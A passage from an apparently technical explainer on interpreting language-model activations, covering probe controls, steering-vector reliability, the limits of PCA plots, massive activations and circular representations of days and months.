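The split between training and held-out data has to keep related inputs together. Otherwise a probe could appear to generalise only because the held-out inputs closely resemble training examples. Gurnee and Tegmark kept all the locations in one New York complex, such as a university, on the same side of the split, and did the same with songs, books and films by the same creator. Held-out dots also stop being a fair test if the researcher uses them to choose the layer.

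Separation on held-out data can still come from a confound throughout the dataset. If every true statement is shorter than every false one, the held-out dots will separate by length just as well as the training dots.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Another check is to shuffle the labels at random, refit the axes and redraw the plot. If the shuffled labels separate as well as the real ones, the number of points and dimensions is enough to explain the picture. With 200 points in 4,096 dimensions of equal noise, shuffled labels would give a gap of about 9.1σ, varying by only about 0.1σ between shuffles. A real difference of 4σ would give a gap of 9.9σ, which is clearly larger even though the two plots would look alike. Shuffling can detect a difference, but held-out points are needed to show how well the axis separates new data.

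The right way to shuffle labels depends on which explanation the researcher wants to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* used probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to success when transplanted. Activations from earlier steps succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by recognising position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes had a higher AUROC than those given shuffled labels in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, which position alone can't explain.

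A control task gives the same random label to related inputs, so that the probe can learn it and do well even on held-out data. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the idea in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using ELMo, a language model from 2018. The probe's real task was to identify parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it for every occurrence of the word. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising the words and memorising their labels.

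| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. The two probes were equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network probe was far better at memorising words, so its accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence that ELMo's activations encode parts of speech. Barez and colleagues likewise say that when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether a probe has used the intended property or something spurious.

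The same test works for a plot of true and false statements about cities. The researcher labels each country "true" or "false" at random, gives every statement about a country that country's label, and fits a plane to these labels. If held-out statements also separate by label in this plane, recognising the country is enough to produce a separation.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the design of control tasks. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best strategy is therefore pure memorisation, which makes the control task a poor imitation of a linguistic task. Selectivity is still useful for measuring how much a probe could gain by recognising words, but it doesn't test for other shortcuts, such as sentence length.

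### A plane from one dataset applied to another

Fitting the plane on one dataset and plotting another is a stricter test, because the second dataset can differ from the first in template, topic or vocabulary. Marks and Tegmark did this with principal components, and the same approach works for axes chosen with labels. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out one type of place while fitting the probes, the error for Llama-2-70B rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, so the probes don't depend on separate latitude directions for each type of place.

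A failure is harder to interpret because the original separation may have come from a peculiarity of the first dataset, or the property may lie along a different direction in the second dataset, as it does for negated statements in some layers.

The second dataset may also separate in the expected direction but lie to one side of the old boundary. Something similar happened with release dates, where leaving out a type of work, such as books, raised the error for Llama-2-70B from 0.159 to 0.271. The predicted order of the dates remained largely correct, so Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the uneven distribution of types of work over time caused a constant offset. In a plot, the researcher can remove such an offset by centring each dataset on its own average if the classes have similar proportions in both.

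Even if a plane chosen on one dataset also separates true from false statements in another, the same alternative explanation could apply to both. For example, a plane that separates true from false affirmative statements about both cities and Spanish translations might show either whether a statement is true or how probable it is.

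## Whether visible separation predicts successful steering

Researchers often plot activations because they hope to steer a model. If two classes separate in the plot, it is tempting to conclude that adding the arrow between them will turn one kind of output into the other. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The activations of the two classes separate, including those of new inputs.
2. They separate because of the behaviour that the researcher has named, and not because of something that accompanies it.
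3. The network uses the direction between the classes to produce its output.
4. Adding the vector to a new input changes the output as intended.

Held-out data can establish the separation. The other premises need further evidence, much of which comes from work on a single steering method.

### Contrastive activation addition

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) introduced a method that computes steering vectors from multiple-choice questions. For example, a question that tests for a preference for immediate rewards might offer (A) 100 dollars after a week or (B) 10 dollars right now. The researcher runs the model on the question twice, once with B, the impatient answer, filled in and once with A. The researcher records the activation at the answer letter each time, then subtracts the activation for A from the activation for B.

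The steering vector is the average of these differences over hundreds of questions, which equals the difference of means. To steer, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector at every token after the user's prompt.

### Answer letters in the plot

The two activations in a pair differ in the behaviour they express, but also in the letter. *TopoSteer* (2026), which proposes a way to choose the layer for steering, writes the difference for question i as

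±t + bᵢ

where t is the difference between the two answer tokens and bᵢ is the difference due to the behaviour. The question itself cancels, as in other contrast pairs.

If A is the answer that matches the behaviour for a fraction p of the questions, the average difference is (2p − 1)t plus the average of the bᵢ. With p = 0.5, the letter terms cancel. With p = 0.9, the steering vector contains 0.8t, so it partly steers towards the letter A. A plot coloured by behaviour could then show two fairly clean clusters even if every bᵢ were zero.

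The researchers who introduced the method checked their PCA plots for this problem. The dots always separated by letter, so they checked whether the dots also separated by behaviour. For refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat, separation by behaviour is not yet visible at layer 9 and appears suddenly at layer 10. For the behaviours they studied, it emerged about a third of the way through the network.

The layer 10 plot rules out the letter as the only cause of the separation, but other causes are still possible. The model can attend to the answer that the letter stands for, and answers that refuse a request may share wording or tone. The second premise therefore needs a separate check for each plausible confound.

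### Better separation, weaker steering

*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) provides a direct test of whether the direction that best separates two classes also steers best. The researchers wanted to reduce unnecessary calls to external tools, such as running code. Their prompts made the model start each step with a heading like "Reasoning" or "Code". They recorded the activation at the marker that opens the heading, just before the model writes the label, and subtracted the average activation for tool headings from the average for reasoning headings.

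At layer 45 of Llama-3.1-70B, they compared this difference of means with four other directions, all scaled to the same length. They measured separation on validation activations and steering on 200 held-out maths problems, counting fewer tool calls as stronger steering.

| Direction | Separation (AUROC) | Tool calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.945 | 0.235 |
| Difference of means, rescaled by the spread of each coordinate | 0.961 | 0.405 |
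| Linear probe | 1.000 | 1.235 |
| Random direction | 0.614 | 1.680 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.631 | 1.755 |

The probe separated the classes perfectly, but steering with it led to only 26% fewer tool calls than steering with a random direction. Steering with the difference of means led to 86% fewer. The rescaled difference of means, which is a step towards Fisher's discriminant, lies between the probe and the difference of means in both columns. *AXBENCH* found a similar gap between probes and differences of means in smaller models.

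This single comparison, on one model and one task, shows that ranking directions by how well they separate the classes can put them in the wrong order for steering. It doesn't show that steering works without separation, because the best steering direction also separated the classes well.

Chen and colleagues also found that the activations at tool headings in this model were nearly perpendicular to the steering vector, which they consider a sign of irregular geometry. But cosines with uncentred activations are a poor measure of separation. Suppose the activations have length 100, and their coordinates along the vector average 3 for reasoning and −3 for tool use, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The average cosines are only 0.03 and −0.03, but the class means are 6 standard deviations apart.

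The evidence that the model uses the direction comes from interventions. On maths problems, adding the vector reduced Llama-3.1-70B's average number of tool calls from 3.53 to 0.82, and removing the activations' component along it raised the average to 4.31. The two interventions also had opposite effects on the number of tool calls in the other four models in the study.

### Different vectors with similar effects

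Successful steering still doesn't show that a vector is the model's only direction for a behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many other vectors would do the same. A language model computes a score called a logit for each possible next token. For a small steering strength α, the change in the logits is approximately

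αJv

where J, the Jacobian, is the table of rates at which each logit changes with each number in the activation. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect on the output.

For example, suppose the output depends only on the first of two coordinates. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) then steer equally well, even though they are 79 degrees apart. Testing the output could not show which of them is the "real" direction of the behaviour.

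The argument assumes that the network is smooth, the prompts are varied enough to reveal the behaviour, steering has some effect, and the linear approximation holds. It also needs a suitable v₀, which may not exist. A model has many more logits than an activation has dimensions, so the logits could in principle respond to almost every direction. J also varies from prompt to prompt, and v₀ would need to have no effect on the logits for any prompt.

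Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that about 94% of activation space has no effect on the output in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and about 86% in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. These figures are unreliable because they count the directions in which activations hardly varied across 200 prompts, rather than using the Jacobian to measure how the output responds. A network may respond strongly to a change that ordinary prompts seldom produce. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 directions, so this method would count at least 95% of a 4,096-dimensional space as having no effect, regardless of how the network used it. The percentages also don't match the reported counts, since 57 varying directions out of 4,096 would leave 98.6% of the space without effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified the link between low variance and lack of effect.

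Their measurements of the logits suggest that much less of the space is inert. When they added a random vector perpendicular to v and of the same length, the logits changed 54 to 84% as much as they did in response to v in Llama, and 85 to 105% as much in Qwen. They point out that replacing v with a random vector changed the logits even more. But replacing v also moves the activation about 1.4 times as far as adding the perpendicular vector does, so one would expect a larger change even if no direction were inert.

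The scores for traits such as formality and politeness were more stable. Across five traits, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 changed the average score by about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. The scores would also be close if neither vector had much effect on the trait. In a test on different kinds of prompts, some differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 standard deviations, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to noisy classifiers.

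The experiments therefore support a weaker claim than the theorem: different vectors can have similar effects on one measured trait while changing the rest of the output in different ways. So a vector that makes text more formal isn't necessarily the model's direction for formality.

### Inputs that steer the wrong way

A steering vector that works on average can still fail on many individual inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested contrastive activation addition on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat. For a substantial share of inputs, steering made the intended answer less likely. The models' preference for certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", explained part of this, even though the training data were balanced. The same datasets tended to be hard to steer in both models, and the vectors had less effect when the test prompts contained additional instructions.

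In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun investigated why, using 36 of these datasets and the 2023 model Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each dataset, which covered a single behaviour, he computed a steering vector at layer 13 from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others.

For each test question, he subtracted the logit of the non-matching answer from the logit of the matching one, and measured how much steering changed this difference. If the difference rises from −1 to −0.5, the effect is 0.5, so steering has worked in the intended direction even though the non-matching answer still has the higher logit. A negative effect means that steering lowered the difference instead of raising it.

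Steering had a positive effect on average, but it had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test questions. That share ranged from 3% for the most reliable dataset to 50% for the least reliable.

### How well geometry predicts success

Braun tested two predictors of these results. Directional agreement is the average cosine between the steering vector and the activation differences for the individual questions. The discriminability index d′ measures the separation that a plot would show along the line through the two class averages:

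d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the averages of the two classes along the line, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations.

Directional agreement and d′ can disagree. Suppose the non-matching activations for three questions have coordinates 0, 10 and 20 along the steering vector, the matching ones have 1, 11 and 21, and the activations in each pair are otherwise identical. Every pair differs by 1 in the same direction, so directional agreement is perfect, and adding 1 along the steering vector turns each non-matching activation into its partner. But d′ is only 0.12, and the two classes would overlap almost completely in a plot. Steering may therefore still work when the classes overlap in a plot that doesn't show which dots are paired.

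Across the 36 datasets, both measures had statistically significant rank correlations with the average effect and with the share of questions on which steering had the opposite effect. The lengths of the vectors indicate how closely the differences for individual questions agreed in direction. A single question's difference was typically about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences in a dataset have the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector is the inverse of this ratio. That gives about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets, which corresponds to an angle of about 60 degrees, and less than 0.25 for the least steerable.

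Answer letters may account for some of this disagreement. Balancing the letters cancels t in the average, but each single difference still contains t or −t. If t is perpendicular to the behaviour's direction and 1.7 times as long as the behaviour's part of the difference, the cosine between a single difference and the average is only about 0.5, even if bᵢ is the same for every question.

Braun concludes that a constant vector is too simple to capture some behaviours. In an earlier paper on the same experiments, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues also thought it plausible that the model does have a consistent direction but the training examples failed to bring it out.

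Steering failed less often in datasets with good geometry, but it still failed on some questions. In the six most steerable datasets, it had the opposite of the intended effect on 9.5% to 22.5% of questions, depending on the type of prompt used to compute the vectors. In the six least steerable, it did so on around half.

Measured separation also depends on the choice of axis. In less steerable datasets, the classes overlapped along the difference of means, but they separated along the direction found by Fisher's discriminant and overlapped only a little along the one found by logistic regression. That separation is weak evidence, because Braun fitted both classifiers to the 1,000 activations he plotted, far fewer than the 4,096 dimensions. The d′ values for Fisher's discriminant had no significant correlation with those for the difference of means, which doesn't fit well with Braun's conclusion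 that separation predicts reliability whatever the projection.

### Raising agreement without improving steering

Braun also compared seven types of prompt for computing the vectors. Some added an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, some added five worked examples, and some left out the answer letter. Vectors computed for the same behaviour from different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but no type clearly steered better than the others.

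This is more convincing evidence than the estimates of inert space that a useful vector isn't unique. But the vectors weren't interchangeable. Their success was strongly correlated across datasets but much less correlated across individual questions, where some correlations were negative. Two vectors could therefore be equally reliable overall but fail on different inputs.

Adding instructions or examples made the activation differences agree more closely, but steering did not clearly improve. One likely reason is that the same instruction appears in every pair, so the differences can agree because of the instruction rather than the behaviour. Braun's test questions had no added instructions, which may have put vectors from prompts with instructions at a disadvantage. Still, directional agreement seems more useful for comparing behaviours under one prompt format than for comparing formats.

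Braun notes that his results are correlations and that a coherent linear representation of the behaviour could explain both the geometry and the success of steering. The results also come from one model, one layer and multiple-choice questions, so the failure rates may not hold for current models or free-form text, which would need to be tested separately.

### Using a plot to choose what to test

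Plots can help researchers narrow down which layers and vectors to test, even if visible separation doesn't guarantee successful steering. A researcher can record activations at every layer in one pass over a few hundred inputs, while a steering test needs new runs for each layer, vector and strength.

The evidence only loosely supports using plots to choose a layer for steering. In Llama 2, separation by refusal appeared at layer 10, and *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found that steering worked best at layers 11 to 13 for the seven behaviours it tested. A plot would have correctly ruled out the earliest layers. But separation often persists long after the best layer for steering. For example, true and false statements about cities stayed separate from around layer 8 to layer 32 in Long and colleagues' plots, so such a plot gives no upper limit on which layers to try.

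The best layer also varies between models and behaviours. *How Far Can You Steer?* reports layers 12 to 16 as best for Llama 3.1 and layers 17 to 19 of 28 for Qwen2.5. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) found layer 29 best in Llama 3 70B, while Chen and colleagues chose layer 45 for tool use in Llama-3.1-70B. Researchers therefore usually need to test several middle layers.

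The difference of means is a better first steering vector to try than the direction that separates the classes most cleanly. If its d′ and directional agreement are both low, Braun's results suggest steering is likely to be unreliable, though it is worth first checking whether answer letters or another feature of the format is causing the low values.

A plot can't show which steering strength, α, to use. The dots keep moving in a straight line as α grows, even after the behaviour stops increasing. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, steering made the intended answers more frequent only at strengths between 0 and 2 in Llama 3 8B, and between 0 and 6 in the 70B model.

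The researcher should test the intervention on new inputs and compare it with a random vector of the same length. They should report the share of inputs that steer the wrong way as well as the average effect, and check that the output remains usable. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B had to write its tool calls in JSON, a structured data format. A vector computed from examples in that format reduced tool calls by 73%, as intended, but it also made much of the model's output invalid JSON, so accuracy on the maths problems fell from 33% to 1%.

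## Features that the leading components hide

A PCA plot in which the colours don't separate is weak evidence that the network lacks the property. PCA ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, but a direction's effect on the output also depends on how strongly the later layers respond to it. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) expresses this as a product,

importance = variance × sensitivity

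and PCA measures only the first factor.

Suppose the layer just before a network's output represents two properties, each present in half of the inputs. The class averages are 10 units apart for the first property and 1 unit apart for the second. The output layer multiplies the first difference by 1 and the second by 10, so each property changes its output by 10. But a difference of δ between the averages of two equally sized classes adds a variance of |δ|²/4, which is 25 for the first property and only 0.25 for the second. If nothing else varies along the second property's direction, any unrelated direction with a standard deviation above 0.5 will come before it in the PCA.

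### One easy feature and one hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann showed in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) that ordinary training can produce such an imbalance. They trained a four-layer perceptron to answer two independent yes-or-no questions about a list of zeros and ones. The easy question was whether one particular input was 1. The hard question was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, so changing any one of the four reversed the answer. The remaining inputs were noise.

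The trained network answered both questions perfectly on new inputs. But in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%, according to the follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*. Variance grows with the square of the distance between the class averages, so the averages were about 3.2 times (√10) as far apart for the easy feature as for the hard one.

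A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters of activations, one for each answer to the easy question. The answer to the hard question made no visible difference, so a reader could easily conclude that the network had learned only the easy one. The hard feature appeared on the third component. When the researchers trained networks on more easy features, each additional one moved the hard feature back one component, so it appeared on the sixth when there were four easy features. t-SNE showed the hard feature more clearly when there were few easy ones, but with four it was difficult to see there too.

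The researchers also tested the output layer on only the leading components. With two components, the network answered the easy question perfectly, but its answers to the hard question stayed at chance until they kept four. The hard feature separates along the third component in the plots, but keeping three wasn't enough, perhaps because the output layer reads the feature from more than one component. Removing the leading components and keeping the rest damaged the easy feature first.

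To check that the network uses both features, Lampinen and colleagues steered it with the difference of means for each feature. Steering with either one could reverse the network's answer to that feature's question for every test input without changing its answers to the other question. A smaller step was enough for the hard feature, as expected, since its class means are closer together.

### Why the easy feature takes up more variance

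One cause of the gap in variance between the easy and hard features is that the network learned the easy one first. A linear classifier could read the easy feature from the untrained network's activations with at least 98% accuracy, and the network learned to output it almost immediately. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, it can compute whether exactly one of X and Y is true as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X", and each method leaves different intermediate results in the activations. Some of the variance connected with a nonlinear feature therefore reflects the steps used to compute it rather than its final value.

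To include those steps, the researchers measured the variance explained by all 16 combinations of the four inputs to the hard question. A large gap remained, but it vanished when they also trained the network on the hard question first.

Features also explained less variance when they were present in 10% of the inputs instead of 50%. The researchers attribute this to rare features receiving fewer updates during training. Part of the effect is arithmetic, because unbalanced classes add less variance even if the distance between their averages stays the same.

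Transformers trained on sequences of letters also represented a feature more strongly if it was simpler or if they had to report it earlier. But there were exceptions, so a feature missing from a plot is not necessarily a complicated one. Some perceptrons trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units, and certain optimizers represented the hard feature slightly more strongly at the end of training. A ResNet, a type of image network, represented shape more strongly than colour, although it learned colour first.

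### A hidden property in a language model

All these networks were small and had artificial tasks. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found that PCA also missed a property in a language model. They trained Llama-3.2-1B further on six sets of facts about famous people, one set after another, with made-up aliases in place of the names. Linear probes distinguished aliases in the first set from those in the last with about 90% accuracy, including aliases not used to fit the probes.

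In a version with two stages, the leading components explained less than 10% of the variance and showed no separation between the stages. For the six-stage version, the researchers also ran PCA on the averages of the six stages. The averages lay along a slight curve in the resulting plane, but the stages overlapped heavily there, and the plane captured only 1.13% of the variance of the individual activations.

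With extra training, the model could report the stage of new aliases with about 80% accuracy. This case differs from the hard feature in that Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't claim that the model uses this information in normal operation.

### Simplified models and unfamiliar inputs

Leading components that account for a network's behaviour on familiar data may not account for it on new kinds of input. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a two-layer transformer trained on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and at most ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Its second attention layer does this by comparing a query vector for the current position with a key vector for each position so far.

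The researchers used singular value decomposition, a method closely related to PCA, to find the leading directions of the keys and queries on 1,000 training strings. They then reduced the keys and queries to those directions and compared the simplified model's predictions with the original's.

The simplified model with four directions agreed with the original almost 100% of the time on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. On strings with deeper nesting than in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. A simplified model with eight directions did poorly on some strings with 11 or 12 levels of nesting that the original handled correctly.

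The leading directions seem to capture coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even. This may be enough for most familiar strings, but the model needs finer distinctions for the others.

Friedman and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the simplified model lacks these distinctions. Familiar strings may hardly vary along a direction that matters for new ones. If so, including new kinds of string when computing the components would help. Alternatively, the model may represent the finer distinctions only weakly on all strings, and then more varied data would help less. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

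Larger transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code gave similar results. The researchers reduced one attention head at a time to 16 of its 64 dimensions and checked how often the prediction stayed the same, counting only characters that the original model had predicted correctly. Agreement was lower for JavaScript, PHP and Go than for Java. It fell most when they simplified a head that appeared to help the model copy earlier words, dropping on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language. More deeply nested Java code showed no such gap, so not every change in the data exposes a missing feature.

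### Computing on encrypted data

In principle, the information a system uses can be much harder to find than a feature with little variance. Lampinen and colleagues' extreme case is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it first.

A simple scheme for addition illustrates homomorphic encryption. To encrypt a number from 0 to 99, add a secret random key and keep only the last two digits. With the keys 57 and 81, the numbers 12 and 30 become 69 and 11. A computer can add 69 and 11 to get 80 without having the keys or the original numbers. Someone who knows the keys adds them to get 138, keeps the last two digits, and subtracts 38 from 80 to get 42, the sum of 12 and 30. Fully homomorphic encryption allows any computation built from additions and multiplications.

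A system can compute with information without representing it in a readable form. If a network did this, a plot of its activations wouldn't show what it was computing, and linear probes would fail as well. A negative result from a plot or probe therefore doesn't prove that the information is absent.

The example of homomorphic encryption doesn't show that trained networks hide information like this. Such encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar practical constraints may push networks towards simpler representations. A network's answer must also be in a form that its output layer can use. In the two-question network, that layer was linear, so both answers had to be linearly decodable just before it, however little variance they had.

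### Very large activations in a few tokens

In language models, the first component is often unrelated to the content of the text. At a few token positions, usually including the first, some coordinates of the activation take enormous values, called massive activations. These values arise in early layers and depend little on the input, and later layers attend heavily to the tokens that carry them. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the activation of such a token in Qwen3-4B keeps nearly the same direction across inputs and across the layers after the massive activations appear.

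Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect on PCA in ten models, using Wikipedia text and activations from all token positions. At each model's middle layer, the first component captured between 70% of the variance (Gemma-2-9B) and 99.9% (Qwen-2.5-7B).

A small fraction of the tokens can cause this. Suppose 1% of the activations lie 1,000 units from the rest. This separation adds a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900 along one direction. If the total variance of the other activations is 4,100, as in the earlier example with two classes 4 units apart, this direction accounts for about 71% of the total variance. The plot then shows two clumps 1,000 units apart, and the distance between the two classes is 0.4% of the plot's width.

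Plotting one late-token activation per input can avoid the problem in some models. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each text reduced the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stayed at 99.7%, so other tokens must be affected too. The share also varies by layer. In Pythia-1.4B, it was 93 to 94% at layers 3 and 12 but 11% at the last layer.

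Even a plot that shows nearly all the variance can miss most of what a model needs for its predictions. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) tested this in GPT-2 (2019) by keeping only the 32 leading components of the final layer. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 29.3 to 269. A model choosing evenly among N tokens has a perplexity of N. GPT-2 is an unusually bad case, because in three other models the variance was spread over more directions, and the directions with the most variance were roughly the ones that mattered for the output.

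### Five hidden processes in eleven components

The leading components sometimes show only part of the real structure. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) trained a small transformer on sequences generated by five independent random processes, two with four symbols each and three with three. Each token combined one symbol from every process, giving 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 432 possible tokens. To predict the next token well, the network must track all five processes.

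For each process, the table lists the components of the 128-dimensional activations at layer 1 that showed it best. A and B stand for the processes with four symbols.

| Process | Best seen in components | Other processes visible in the same view |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | B |
| B | 3 and 4 | A and C |
| C | 5, 6 and 7 | B and E |
| D | 8, 9 and 11 | E |
| E | 9, 10 and 11 | D |

A researcher using the standard plot of the first two components would have found at most two of the five processes. The views also overlap, so a component doesn't belong to a single process. This fits a general limitation of PCA that Barez and colleagues describe, which is that its components must be perpendicular even though the features in a network may be correlated or partly overlap.

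Levinson chose these views knowing the true symbols of every process. A researcher without that knowledge would have had to search 55 pairs and 165 triples of components.

### Plotting later components

The simplest remedy is to plot later components too, as Elman did with the eleventh in 1991. But the number of pairs to plot grows quickly, from 55 for 11 components to 190 for 20.

Searching many plots also raises the chance of finding a separation that isn't real, though this is mainly a problem for small datasets. If the labels are random, the largest gap between the class averages along any of 20 components is typically about 0.95 standard deviations for 20 activations, but only about 0.3 for 200, which is too small to notice in a plot. A more common problem is that later components often have similar variances, which makes their directions unstable.

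### Rescaling the activations

Rescaling can stop a few large values from dominating the plot. Lee divided each Gemma 3 4B activation by its length, which reduces the influence of very long activations but discards any information in the length.

Whitening goes further and divides each component by its standard deviation, so that all of them have the same variance. This also magnifies noise, because a component with a standard deviation of 0.01 becomes 100 times larger whether or not the network uses it. The two-question network outputs two weighted sums, so its answers depend on at most two dimensions of the preceding layer. Giving every dimension equal weight would fill most plots with variation that has no effect on the answers.

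Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so PCA can no longer rank them. The researcher needs labels or another criterion to choose a direction, such as how far a projection departs from a bell curve. Whitening also changes the angles between directions, so the researcher has to undo the rescaling before using a direction from a whitened plot as a steering vector.

### Removing known nuisance directions

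A researcher who knows a nuisance direction v can subtract each activation's projection onto v before running PCA, as when constructing a labelled plane. If v was one of the leading components, each later component then moves up one place.

Delisle and Tan tested how removing the first component affects sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder trained on the original activations of Qwen-2.5-7B reproduced 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. Removing that component before training reduced the error outside it by about a third. The researchers added the component back before passing the reconstructed activations to the language model, because the model's attention mechanism depends on it. Researchers who remove a direction for a plot should likewise keep it when running the model.

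Removing v also removes part of any concept whose direction isn't perpendicular to it. A concept at 45 degrees to v loses half of its variance. If the first component is the concept itself, the concept disappears from the plot, so it's worth checking what a component represents before removing it.

Leaving out the affected tokens may be enough to deal with massive activations, though the plot then shows nothing about those tokens. In tests on Qwen models, Delisle and Tan dropped activations more than five times as long as the median, which removed only about 0.8% of them. The change in the autoencoders' errors suggests that the dominant direction's share of the variance fell from about 99% to about 3%.

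### The grand tour

The grand tour, which Daniel Asimov developed in the early 1980s, replaces a single plot with an animation. The plane of projection turns smoothly through the space, and the dots move with it. If the animation ran forever, it would come arbitrarily close to every possible plane. A viewer may therefore notice a cluster or gap that isn't visible in any plot of two principal components.

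The tour rarely shows a given direction at close to full length when there are many dimensions. If it spends equal time on all planes, the earlier formula for random planes gives the share of time that a direction's visible length exceeds a given value. With ten dimensions, the visible length would exceed 0.7 about 7% of the time, and with twenty, about 0.2%. With 4,096, it would practically never reach 0.5.

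A researcher therefore has to reduce the activations to around ten dimensions before starting the tour. If they use PCA for this, the tour can reveal the hard feature in the two-question network, which appeared between the third and sixth components, but not a feature that lies outside the first ten components.

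## Circles, curves and triangles in activation plots

When a property has several values in a natural order, such as the days of the week, the dots in a plot may form a circle, an arc or a spiral. Experiments sometimes support the idea that the network stores the property in that shape. The plot alone doesn't show this, because PCA also produces smooth curves from random data if neighbouring points lie close together.

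### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles in three language models. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they grouped sparse autoencoder features with similar directions, kept only the part of each activation that one group accounted for, and ran PCA on the result. One group showed the days of the week in calendar order around a circle, usually in components 2 and 3, because the first component measured how strongly the group was active. Another group showed the months.

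They also gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B completed 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B completed 29. They tested whether the models use the circle in three steps.

1. Reduce the activations at the day's token to their first five principal components.
2. Fit a linear map from these components to a circle, with the seven days at equal angles.
3. Move the activation to the point for a different day, and replace everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts.

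In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. When the researchers tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

The fit in step 2 is weak evidence by itself because it uses five free weights per coordinate to place only seven day averages. If the five components contained only differences between days, a fit to a circle with the days in scrambled order would still explain five sixths of the variance on average. The first two components showed a circle at many layers without any labels, which is better evidence. The plane from the autoencoder also worked nearly as well as the fitted plane for interventions at layer 8 of Mistral 7B, and it still worked at layer 6, where the plane fitted to the five components at layer 8 had no effect.

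GPT-2 also has the circle, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, about as many as guessing would. Even in the models that can do the task, the intervention shows only that later layers read the day from this plane, not that they add days by moving around the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites later evidence that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle for the calculation.

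### Why a straight vector leaves the circle

A circle needs two coordinates. Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees and each following day 51.4 degrees further around. A probe along Monday's direction gives Tuesday and Sunday the same score, 0.62. Two probes, one for the cosine of the angle and one for the sine, give each day a different pair of scores. The representation is still linear in the sense that it lies in a plane, as Engels and colleagues point out, but no single direction captures it.

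Steering is harder. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), and adding it to Monday gives Tuesday. Adding it to Friday, which is at 206 degrees, gives (−1.28, 0.35), which lies outside the circle at an angle of 165 degrees. The nearest day to that point is Thursday, so the vector moves Friday roughly one day back instead of one day forward.

Averaging over more examples doesn't produce a single vector that moves every day forward by one. The seven steps from each day to the next lead back to the start, so their sum and average are both zero. The researcher instead has to rotate the activation within the plane, which means adding a different vector for each starting day.

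### Seven states or a continuous ring

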